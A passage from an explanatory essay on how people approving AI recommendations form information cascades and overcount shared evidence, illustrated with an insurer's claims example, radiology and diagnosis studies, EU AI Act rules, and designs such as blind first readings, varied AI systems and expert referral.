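Overcounting can cause permanent error even with fine-grained approvals and unlimited evidence. Eyster and Rabin study people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's own signal. Everyone reports an exact probability, and signals can be arbitrarily strong, so rational people would learn the truth. But the third person adds the first person's report to the second's, which already includes the first, and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, and the *t*th person counts it $2^{t-2}$ times.

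Suppose ten handlers record their log-odds in turn, and each adds all the earlier entries to the evidence in her own file. In the tenth entry, the first file has a weight of 256, as much as the other nine together. If the first two files point to the valve and the other eight to the seal, the files together favour the seal by 161 to 1, but the tenth handler is practically certain that it was the valve.

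If the files are all equally strong, the first one determines the office's view unless every later file opposes it. The office is therefore wrong about 30 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as in an ordinary cascade, and it is far more confident. In Eyster and Rabin's simulation, where signal strength varied, about 11 percent of sequences ended in complete confidence in the wrong answer. They also prove that such errors can persist among three people who take turns indefinitely and keep receiving new evidence. Approvers who handle many claims are in a similar position.

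The experiments in which people gave too little weight to others' choices do not rule this out. Eyster and Rabin point out that how people weigh earlier choices against one another matters more in the long run than how they weigh those choices against their own evidence. If each of the ten handlers gives every earlier entry only half its face value, the first two files still outweigh the other eight combined.

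*Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* proves that within any group of people who have observed one another, a rational person imitates, on balance, at most one of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which some people see the record, others decide alone, and nobody knows which is which. In this model, people who only slightly misjudge how many people are in each group still learn the truth. Those who greatly underestimate how many others are copying can become certain of the wrong answer, while those who greatly overestimate it keep changing their minds.

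An insurer can measure the effect of overcounting. If a false claim starts at even odds, a rational person has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99 percent confident in it, whatever kind of evidence they see. If laboratory tests contradict 10 percent of the conclusions that an office records at 99 percent confidence, the office is more confident than its evidence justifies.

### Fragile and durable lock-in

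Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if one more public signal, no stronger than a single person's own, could make the next person's choice depend on private evidence again. After two payments, the log-odds are 1.69. Publishing a 70 percent reliable finding that points to the seal lowers them to 0.85. The next handler's file can then change her decision, even if a thousand payments came before.

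Deference is harder to overturn when the AI is more accurate. One such finding is enough if the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but two are needed at 90 percent and five at 99 percent. Overcounting makes the error even harder to reverse. A handler who treats fourteen copied payments as fourteen separate files will pay, whatever her own file shows, until she has seen thirteen published findings against the valve.

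Retraining can prolong lock-in in a different way, because the system stops producing the evidence that would end it. Suppose an office has made 1,000 payments in a cascade, and a laboratory report that is 95 percent reliable then identifies the seal as the cause. If everyone sees the report, the odds change from 5.4 to 1 for the valve to 3.5 to 1 for the seal, and every later handler holds payment. If the insurer instead trains a model to imitate the 1,000 approved payments and the one corrected claim, a model that reproduced that mix would still recommend paying 99.9 percent of the time.

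The insurer could give the correction more weight only if it had one. In a cascade, the handlers' files still exist, and an insurer that becomes suspicious can reread them. But once the insurer trusts the retrained assistant, it may stop asking plumbers about the seal or sending parts to the laboratory. The plumbers' notes would then never be written and the customers would throw the parts away, so nobody could check them later. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not recover that evidence. The insurer would have to start collecting such evidence again, and it would see no reason to do so in the approvals.

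### Tested code and denied claims

A programming assistant and an assistant that recommends denying claims can both have approvers who click yes without looking, but the two assistants' errors are subject to very different checks.

Suppose an automatic test fails 90 percent of faulty code changes and 1 percent of sound ones. A failure is 90 times as likely for a faulty change as for a sound one, so it provides about as much evidence as five claims files of accuracy 0.7. After a failure, a reviewer who was 97 percent sure that the change was sound should think it 74 percent likely to be faulty. The result arrives within minutes and does not depend on how many people have approved similar code.

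This protection covers only the faults that the test can detect. If the assistant misunderstood the request and wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same mistake. If this happens with half of all faults, faulty code passes 55 percent of the time, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, lower than that of a single claims file. Code with a security hole that no test covers passes as easily as sound code. Tests also give no information about the alternatives. A team may keep copying a clumsy design that passes every test, much as people in Cao and colleagues' model keep choosing A.

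Now suppose the assistant recommends denying a type of claim, staff approve the denials, and nobody checks them unless a customer appeals. Of 1,000 denials, 200 are wrong, and 2 percent of the wrongly denied customers appeal and win. The insurer sees four reversals, an apparent error rate of 0.4 percent. If 400 denials were wrong instead, the insurer would see eight reversals, and the apparent rate would still be below 1 percent. If the insurer uses every denial that stands as training data, 196 of the original 200 wrong denials become examples of correct decisions.

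| Premise | Code fault that a test covers | Code fault outside the tests | Denied claim that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals are coarse | True, but the test adds its own result | True | True |
| Private evidence is limited | False once the test fails | True unless a reviewer finds the fault | True unless the customer sends strong evidence |
| Approvers share a source | True of reviewers, but not of an independent test | True, and the tests may share it too | True if all staff see the same recommendation |
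| Outcomes arrive late or never | False | Often true until the program breaks | True |
| Readers count approvals as independent | Possible, but the test can overrule them | Possible | Possible, with nothing to correct them |

The delay also determines how far an error spreads. If a test catches a mistake in ten minutes, the team may have to fix only one change. An assistant that repeats the mistake twenty times a week will have made about 260 copies after three months. Before anyone notices, those copies can serve as precedents or training examples, so correcting the original leaves most of the error in place. If the mistake is wrongly denying claims, the number keeps growing for as long as the affected customers accept the decisions.

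## Rules that keep judgments independent

An insurer that cannot check every decision against an outcome can still limit how far its staff's judgments share a source. Many judgments add up to a reliable answer only if they are independent given the truth. Two judgments meet this condition if, once the true cause is fixed, an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely:

$$P(\text{both wrong}\mid\text{truth}) = P(\text{A wrong}\mid\text{truth})\times P(\text{B wrong}\mid\text{truth}).$$

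Handlers who judge independently may still agree often, because the same broken valve produced the evidence in both their files. If two handlers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong 19.5 percent of the time. At that correlation, two matching decisions provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

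Using separate reviewers does not guarantee independent judgments. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reread mammograms that a colleague or an AI had already marked. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52 readings (62 percent). When the first reader had found it, the second missed it in 13 of 316 (4 percent). If the readings had been independent, the two miss rates would have been similar. The marks may have influenced the second readers, but some cancers are also harder for anyone to see, and hiding the marks would not make those cancers easier to detect.

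The news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed shows the same clustering. Eight separate groups judged each story with the AI's verdict available, and the share that agreed with it ranged from 12 percent on one story to 100 percent on another, a much wider spread than chance would produce. Rules about who sees what can remove the influence of colleagues and the AI, but not that of a misleading story or photograph.

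Requiring a separate click for each approval does not guarantee independent judgments. A handler who has misread an exclusion will repeat the mistake in every approval it affects, even if she never sees anyone else's verdicts.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

The software can hide the AI's recommendation until the handler has recorded her own reading of the file. Many people give too much weight to what they see first, and this rule may reduce that. It also preserves a record of a reading that the recommendation could not have influenced. For someone who weighs evidence perfectly, the order makes no difference to the final decision, because the log-odds add up to the same total.

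In the news experiment, an AI verdict influenced people as much as 6.1 earlier human judgments when they saw it before forming an impression, and as much as 3.5 when they saw it afterwards. Yet the order barely changed how often the majority was right. When the AI was right, so was the majority in 71 percent of groups under either order. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in 13 of 40 groups that saw the verdict first and 15 of 40 that saw it later. All 11 people sided with the AI in 4 percent of the groups that saw the verdict first and 12 percent of those that saw it later, the opposite of what showing it later should produce.

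Lu and colleagues' estimates suggest a reason. When people judged first, they gave the AI only about 10% less weight, but gave other people's judgments about 50% more. The comparison is rough, because one group's choices may have been more random than the other's. Still, an office that hides the AI's recommendation but displays fourteen earlier approvals may replace one shared influence with another.

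Radiology offers more direct tests. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 percent, so findings just below and just above that threshold differed little except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20 percent of findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25 and 40 percent, so the flag had about half as much effect on them.

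Radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate than the others, but only when the AI was wrong. On findings where the right answer was clearest, they were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. On these figures, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right far more often. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance.

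A larger trial also found that judging first did little to help the person deciding. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 before or after diagnosing written cases themselves. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75 percent.

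In the same trial, doctors also seemed to influence the AI. Those who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. An insurer should therefore have the assistant complete its recommendation before receiving the handler's reading. Otherwise, the assistant may agree with the handler because it relied on that reading.

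The systematic review *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* found two lung-scan studies that compared the orders. Radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI's marks, but they took longer. In the other trials, the veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image under either order, while the doctors who judged first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

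Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues summarise research in which such designs improved performance and reduced reliance on AI but made decisions slower. Earlier experiments on judging first had mixed results. One found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations, another found marginal gains in accuracy, and a third found no difference.

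### What a first judgment is worth if people switch

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may still change their minds too often or too rarely once they see it. In the Anthropic trial, 60 percent of analysts who had taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. By contrast, the veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 findings and kept their provisional diagnosis in about 95 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed.

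Changing a judgment after seeing the AI's opinion can also improve it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first had their final diagnosis and next steps scored before and after they saw the AI's opinion. Their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A rule that discouraged them from changing their minds would probably have prevented more improvements than declines.

The objection is strongest when the office keeps only final decisions. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and each file is right 70 percent of the time, such an office stays at 80 percent accuracy. Accuracy rises with successive handlers if each one records what her file suggests before seeing anything else, then sees the recommendation and every earlier first reading before making the final decision. The first handler still defers to the AI and is right 80 percent of the time, but the fifth is right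 88 percent of the time and the fourteenth about 96 percent, even though the early handlers abandoned their own readings whenever they disagreed with the AI.

Keeping first readings lets approvers give each claimant the best decision available at the time, while still passing the evidence in the file to the next handler. Treating the AI as weak evidence, by contrast, requires early approvers to make worse decisions for the benefit of later approvers.

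The benefit depends on handlers taking the first reading seriously, which they may not do if only the final decision counts. If half of the first readings are random clicks, their accuracy falls from 70 to 60 percent, and each provides less than half as much evidence as a careful reading of the file. The insurer could give handlers a reason to read the file by occasionally comparing their first readings with laboratory findings.

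### Reviewers who cannot see earlier verdicts

Some reviewers can decide without seeing the AI's recommendation or their colleagues' decisions. The economist Daniel Sgroi studied this remedy for herding in *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (2002), where a firm or planner has a group of "guinea pigs" choose on their own evidence before others follow. More guinea pigs give later people better information, but each guinea pig has to decide without information from anyone else.

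The table assumes files that are right 70 percent of the time. It compares the accuracy of a simple majority vote of blind reviewers with the long-run accuracy when later handlers see all the blind verdicts and continue the sequence. The ordinary sequence, without blind reviewers or AI, is right 84.5 percent of the time.

| Blind reviewers | Majority is right | Long-run accuracy if later handlers continue |
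|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 96.7% |

A vote of five handlers is no better than the ordinary sequence. Letting later handlers continue from the five verdicts is better. After a close vote of three to two, one side leads by only one, so the next handler still follows her own file and adds more evidence before a cascade starts.

The best number of blind reviewers depends on how many claims share the same cause. With 100 such claims, about 15 blind reviewers minimise the expected number of wrong decisions, reducing it from about 16 to 7. With 1,000 claims, the best number is about 40, which reduces expected wrong decisions from about 156 to 15. Most of the remaining errors affect claimants whose reviewers decided blind. The insurer could protect these claimants by collecting all the blind readings before deciding any claims, but they would then wait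 longer.

Each reviewer also needs a different file. If fifteen handlers read the same file, a misleading photograph or plumber's note could lead them all to the same mistake, and their majority vote could be little more reliable than one careful reader's judgment.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed routine breast screening records for 1.1 million women in England. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms, and the second could see the first reader's decision in about two-thirds of cases. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, second readers who could see that decision disagreed 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who could not. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, seeing the decision made almost no difference to how often the second reader disagreed.

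In this programme, a third reader or a group arbitrates when the first two readers disagree, so a second reader who goes along with the first can keep a case from getting that review. With blinding, the programme recalled 3.96 percent of women, compared with 4.16 percent without it, and 22.1 percent of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent. The cancer detection rate was about the same. Blinding added little arbitration work, with only about two more disagreements per 1,000 women.

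Blinding may not explain all of the difference, because Cooper and colleagues compared existing practices and did not assign them at random. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though the second reader had not yet made a decision for them to see. The result was similar at six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

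The trade-off can differ in a programme without arbitration. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe, blinded double reading detected 83 percent of cancers, compared with 76 percent without blinding, but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Blinding also has to work in practice. The English second readers could have found the first decision in the paper notes, though they rarely had time. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. An insurer's software should keep earlier verdicts locked until the reviewer has submitted her own, and log any exceptions.

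### Using different AI systems

An insurer could assign different assistants to different handlers. Even handlers who defer completely would then be copying several sources instead of one.

Lu and colleagues simulated this with 60 people, each given an independent AI prediction. The table shows the results for their mixed crowd, in which some people underweight the AI and others overweight it.

| AI accuracy | Measure | One shared AI | Independent AI predictions |
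|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Overall accuracy | 85% | 99% |
| 85% | AI mistakes corrected | 19% | 99% |
| 60% | Overall accuracy | 77% | 88% |
| 60% | AI mistakes corrected | 55% | 83% |

The correction figures for the independent predictions describe cases where the single shared AI would have been wrong. The gains are large because the simulated AIs make their mistakes independently, but real language models do not. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. Both studies predate the current models, but the last finding suggests that better models may make less diverse errors.

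Suppose two assistants are each right 80 percent of the time and both recommend paying a claim. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. If one is wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the other is wrong, the odds are only 6 to 1, not far above the 4 to 1 for a single assistant. They also disagree on 16 percent of claims instead of 32 percent, so their disagreements reveal fewer errors.

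Running one model several times is a poor substitute for using different models, because the model may make the same choices nearly every time, as the agent in the Anthropic trial did when it had no assigned side. Two products with different names may also use the same underlying model, so an insurer should ask its suppliers which model they use.

The insurer can measure the overlap on claims that a laboratory has settled. It compares assistant B's error rate on the claims assistant A got wrong with B's error rate on the claims A got right. If B's error rate is much higher on the claims A got wrong, B is a weak check on A, however accurate B is overall.

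A second assistant requires another contract and more monitoring, and it may be less accurate than the first. Customers with the same damage could also receive different decisions depending on which assistant their handler used. The company could avoid this by running both assistants on every claim and having someone investigate when they disagree.

### Sending selected cases to an expert

An engineer who can take the valve apart would settle most dishwasher claims, but the insurer can't afford one for every claim. Lu and colleagues propose calling an expert when approvers are slow to agree. Suppose the AI is right 60 percent of the time and approvers treat it as weak evidence. A cascade begins if the first approver's file supports the AI, which happens 70 percent of the time when the AI is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. So when the first approver goes against the AI, the chance that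 the AI is wrong rises from 40 percent to 61 percent.

In the simulations, this trigger raised preservation to 100 percent and correction to about 70 percent, assuming the expert never errs. Calling the expert whenever the first approver rejects the recommendation gives the same figures, but requires an expert for 46 percent of claim series. It raises the office's accuracy from 78 to 88 percent, as would sending a random 46 percent of series to the expert.

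The trigger does no better than chance here because every cascade in this model begins when the evidence on record reaches roughly the same strength, so late cascades are wrong about as often as early ones, around 22 percent of the time. Slow agreement suggests that the assistant may be wrong, but the approvers who caused the delay are often already correcting the mistake. The trigger is therefore more useful for finding the assistant's mistakes than for choosing which decisions to correct.

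The trigger relies on a delay, so it fails completely when people defer immediately. In the simulated mixed crowd with an 85 percent accurate AI, it activated and brought in the expert in only 13 percent of groups. The share of AI mistakes corrected rose from 19 to 31 percent, compared with 99 percent when the AI predictions were independent.

First readings are a better trigger because they can reveal disagreement even when every final decision follows the AI. The table assumes an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, files that are right 70 percent of the time, and an expert who is always right. Handlers defer to the AI on every claim the expert does not see.

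| Claims sent to the expert | Share sent | AI errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Random sample | 17% | 17% | 83.4% |
| Two first readings both oppose the AI | 17% | 49% | 89.8% |
| Random sample | 38% | 38% | 87.6% |
| A single first reading opposes the AI | 38% | 70% | 94.0% |

The first readings catch about two or three times as many errors as random selection for the same amount of expert time. The second reading adds little unless it comes from different evidence.

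When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the software should automatically refer the case for a second opinion. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely than the others to want a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have felt less need for a second opinion because they had already committed to an answer.

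Even this trigger misses errors that people and the AI share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not make them too. The insurer should therefore also send the expert a small random sample of claims on which everyone agrees. The expert should judge these claims before seeing the recommendation or the earlier approvals, because otherwise the final check will not be independent of the decisions it is meant to correct.

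### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, addresses parts of this problem for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to make a judgment before seeing the output, or to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a handler could be aware of automation bias and still have no evidence of her own.

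Article 14(5) is closer to an independence rule but covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Two people can verify a match separately without judging it independently. If both rely on the same blurred image and the same AI score, the second may not catch any of the false matches the first confirmed. If neither saw the score or the other's verdict, they would share fewer errors, but both could still make the same mistakes because of the blurred image.

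Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. An assistant that keeps training on its own approved recommendations fits this description well. It is less clear whether the article covers an assistant with fixed parameters that reads a growing file of approved precedents, although the same error can circulate through that file.

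None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market before the requirements apply will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

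The dishwasher assistant would probably not be covered even then, because Annex III's insurance entry lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not decisions on household water damage. An insurer that wanted independent judgments on such claims would have to adopt the rules voluntarily.

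## Rules on what reviewers and AI systems are told

Cascades form because later people can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Blind review addresses this by hiding the earlier choices. An office can instead disclose more, such as how sure each approver was, her reasons and how the case turned out.

### What each disclosure restores

Once a cascade starts, a handler's verdict no longer shows which conclusion her own file supported, though her confidence still can. Carol pays either way, but she is 93 percent sure that the valve is to blame if her file agrees with the earlier payments and 70 percent sure if it doesn't.

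A later reader also needs to know what else the handler had seen. Suppose an AI that is right 80 percent of the time recommends paying, and a handler's file points to the seal. She approves and enters 63 percent for the valve. If the reader knows that she saw the recommendation, they can divide her odds by 4 to remove its effect and see that the file pointed to the seal. Otherwise, they will take her 63 percent as weak support for the valve.

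Stated confidence also needs correcting. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which people judged whether factual statements were true. Participants were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they called certainly false and 16 percent of those they called certainly true. On the log-odds scale, certainty is infinitely strong evidence, so one careless "100 percent" would outweigh every later file. An office should replace each stated figure with the share of past judgments made with that confidence that proved right.

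Handlers who give reasons can pass on their evidence, unless they took those reasons from the assistant. If two handlers cite the same plumber's note, a reader can count that evidence once. A reader who sees only verdicts and confidence figures can't do this.

An outcome, such as a laboratory finding, doesn't depend on what anyone approved. A finding that is 95 percent reliable provides about as much evidence as three and a half files. But many cases never get one.

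### Outcomes for only one of the choices

Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016), in *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, studied decisions in which only one of two choices produces an outcome. Students in groups of eight or nine took turns deciding whether to take a gamble that stood for buying a product of unknown quality. Each had a private signal that was right 56 percent of the time. In some sessions, every purchase produced a public rating that matched the true quality 57 percent of the time. In theory, ratings can break a run of purchases but not a run of refusals, because people who refuse leave no ratings.

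With ratings, cascades of purchases lasted 2.2 decisions on average, compared with 3.2 without them. Conlon and colleagues attribute much of the change to participants buying less eagerly once they had ratings to read. The theory also predicts that ratings will lead people to reject more good products, but the experiment found no significant increase. Participants were so keen to buy that they kept breaking runs of refusals themselves. Without ratings, cascades of purchases were nearly four times as common as cascades of refusals, although the theory predicts equal numbers.

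Claims handlers may not share that eagerness, so the predicted asymmetry could still affect an insurer that tests parts only after paying. Suppose a cascade has already formed among handlers whose files are each right 70 percent of the time, and a laboratory that is right 95 percent of the time starts publishing a finding on every paid claim. The findings will always end a wrong run of payments eventually, but a wrong run of holds will never end because held claims aren't tested. A correct run of payments has a 5.3 percent chance of ending permanently, since one false finding at the start is enough to make every handler hold, and then the findings stop.

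Without the laboratory, the office is wrong 15.5 percent of the time, whichever part is at fault. With the laboratory, the long-run error rate falls to zero when the seal is at fault but rises to 20 percent when the valve is. The average error rate falls to 10 percent, but customers with valid claims are worse off. If the insurer also tests a small random share of held claims, both kinds of error eventually disappear.

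### An approval record for claims

A useful record lets a later reader separate the handler's evidence from the AI's. For one dishwasher claim, it might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence checked | Opened the photographs and plumber's note, but not the service history | Counting each document once and finding what nobody opened |
| View before the AI's advice | Seal, 70 percent | Recovering what the file showed |
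| Order | View entered at 10:14, advice displayed at 10:15 | Checking that the advice could not have influenced the view |
| Adviser | Assistant, version 3, with five precedents in its context | Grouping approvals that share a source |
| Final decision | Pay | Knowing what the company did |
| Outcome | Not tested | Distinguishing "no error found" from "nobody looked" |

A code for each handler would also keep readers from counting one person's repeated misreading as several judgments.

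The software should fill in as much of the form as it can, because people are bad at reporting what influenced them. In the Anthropic trial, only 15 percent of analysts mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. If the form asked "Did the AI influence you?", most handlers might honestly answer no. A reader who treated all of those handlers as independent would overcount almost as badly as before. Logs are also limited, since they show that a handler opened the plumber's note but not that she read it.

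### Two records of ten approvals

Suppose two branches each have ten approvals on file for the same series of dishwasher claims. Both used the same assistant, which is right 80 percent of the time and made one recommendation, to pay. Each handler also had a separate file that indicates the right answer 70 percent of the time. In the north branch, handlers saw the recommendation first and recorded only their approval. In the south branch, handlers recorded their own view before seeing the recommendation or anyone else's view. Seven said valve and three said seal, and then all ten approved.

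| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 10 approvals | 10 approvals |
| Views before the AI's advice | none | 7 valve, 3 seal |
| Evidence to count | one AI recommendation | one AI recommendation and a lead of four files |
| Odds that the valve is to blame | 4 to 1 | 119 to 1 |
| Decision after a 95 percent reliable finding against the valve | hold | pay |

A reader who treated the ten approvals as independent would put the odds at almost 4,800 to 1 in both branches. Lu and colleagues describe outside observers making this mistake. The south branch's record is much the stronger of the two, even though it contains open disagreement. If seven of its handlers had said seal and three had said valve, the odds would be 7.4 to 1 for the seal, even though all ten approved payment.

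These weights assume that handlers read their files. If half of the south branch's first views were random clicks, a lead of seven to three would raise the odds only to about 20 to 1.

An assistant that reads the two records should also check which model gave the advice. If it was the same model as the assistant, the north branch's record contains only the assistant's own earlier recommendation, so the ten approvals should not change its view. The south branch's record adds evidence from four files. Some models ignore a note that several reports share a source, as phi4 did with reprinted news stories. It would be safer for the software to count the independent evidence and give the assistant one summary instead of ten approvals.

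### Explanations that make people defer

More information about the AI can make approvals less useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, a written explanation, or both.

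The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign that the AI was right, but people found it reassuring. Showing people the partial verdicts cut the share of AI errors they caught from 37.5 to 25 percent when the verdicts agreed, and made no difference when they disagreed. All the verdicts came from the same model, so two matching ones were not independent confirmation.

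These figures also show how strongly an approval indicated that the advice was correct. When the partial verdicts agreed but stayed hidden, participants followed 70.8 percent of correct advice and 62.5 percent of wrong advice, a likelihood ratio of 1.13. When the verdicts were visible, the ratio was 1.07. Matching the evidence from one file of accuracy 0.7 would take about 7 approvals at the first ratio and 13 at the second. The exact numbers are uncertain because the catch rates come from only eight cars of each kind.

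Written explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice, without a detectable change in how many errors they caught. Participants who saw everything were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only the overall verdict, but the likelihood ratios of their approvals were nearly the same, at 1.20 and 1.21. They did better because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, which an insurer would miss if it judged explanations by accuracy alone.

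The effect of an explanation can depend on who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first choice. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people with experience. With bar charts, the experienced group switched 59 percent of the time.

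### Advice that replaces checking

Advice can also lead people to gather less evidence of their own. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who sees AI advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 points for the 10 percent of patients who are severely ill, 1 point for the 30 percent at low risk, and minus 3 points for the other 60 percent.

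Without AI, the doctor pays for some tests and achieves an average of 0.364 points per patient, before subtracting the cost of testing. If an AI identifies severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, because finding the few who would benefit slightly is no longer worth the expense. The average falls to 0.30 points, a loss of 17.6 percent. The doctor is better off overall because of the savings on tests, but the patients are worse off.

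Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states, such as a burst valve and a worn seal. It could happen if the insurer also had to consider faulty installation. The proof covers only the quality of one person's decisions. Even with two possible causes, a handler who stops reading her file leaves the next handler no evidence from it.

In the model, making advice more informative or easier to interpret can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of the file, which is a good reason for the approval record to list what the handler checked.

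The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller effect in people. Participants reported using an outside source for 69 percent of statements without an AI estimate and 63 percent with one. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9 percent without the estimate to 72.3 percent with it, so for a single decision the advice more than made up for the reduced checking. Participants did not see one another's answers, so the experiment did not measure any harm to later readers.

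### The case for showing less

If people use detailed advice badly, a simpler version may work better. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each decided 50 simplified versions of real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for every correct decision. In one condition, they had no AI. In another, they saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they saw only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

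With the threshold at 50, specialists were right 74 percent of the time, 4 points more than with the full estimate and 6 more than without AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than with the full estimate. With the threshold at 30 or 70, they did no better than without AI. A specialist who sees an estimate of 58 may refuse the loan even though 58 is slightly in favour of approval. If the screen shows only "above 50", the case looks the same as one with an estimate of 90, and the specialist is more likely to approve it.

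Specialists had no relevant information that the AI lacked, so following its estimates would have made them right 82 percent of the time. The yes/no signal helped because it led them to follow the estimates more closely. But an approver with her own evidence can do better if she sees how confident the AI is. Suppose the AI is 60 percent sure on half of all claims and 90 percent sure on the rest, and these figures are accurate. A handler whose file points to the right decision 70 percent of the time, and who sees the AI's figures, will follow her file on the uncertain claims and the AI on the others, and will be right 80 percent of the time. If she sees only "pay" or "hold", she will always follow the advice, because it is right 75 percent of the time on average, and her approvals will carry no evidence from her file.

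Agarwal and colleagues tested a setting where people had something to contribute because they, unlike the AI, could search the internet. A signal with three levels gave 72.5 percent accuracy, almost the same as the full estimate. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) identifies a more general limit. In its theory, redesigning information is least able to offset biased reasoning in the problems where information is most valuable.

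Another way to show less is to hide the AI's advice only when the AI is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the statements it was most confident about and gave the rest to people. Overall accuracy was 74.9 percent when people saw the AI's estimates for those remaining statements and 74.7 percent when they didn't. On a task like this, an office could hide the advice on uncertain cases with almost no loss of accuracy, and approvers would judge those cases independently of the AI. The experiment used GPT-4o. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the researchers estimate that the AI would do almost as well deciding everything alone.

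### Second opinions and two-sided advice

An insurer with two AI assistants could show both opinions on every claim, or show the second only when a handler asks for it. Suppose each assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and each is wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the other is wrong. A handler who reads every file can ask for the second opinion only when her own reading contradicts the first, which happens on 38 percent of claims. If she weighs her reading and the opinions she sees correctly, she is right 83 percent of the time, the same as if she always saw both opinions.

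A handler who doesn't read her files has no reason to ask, so it is better to show her both opinions every time. The opinions disagree on 16 percent of claims, and if she opens the files for those, she also reaches 83 percent. But her approvals on the other 84 percent then use no information from the files.

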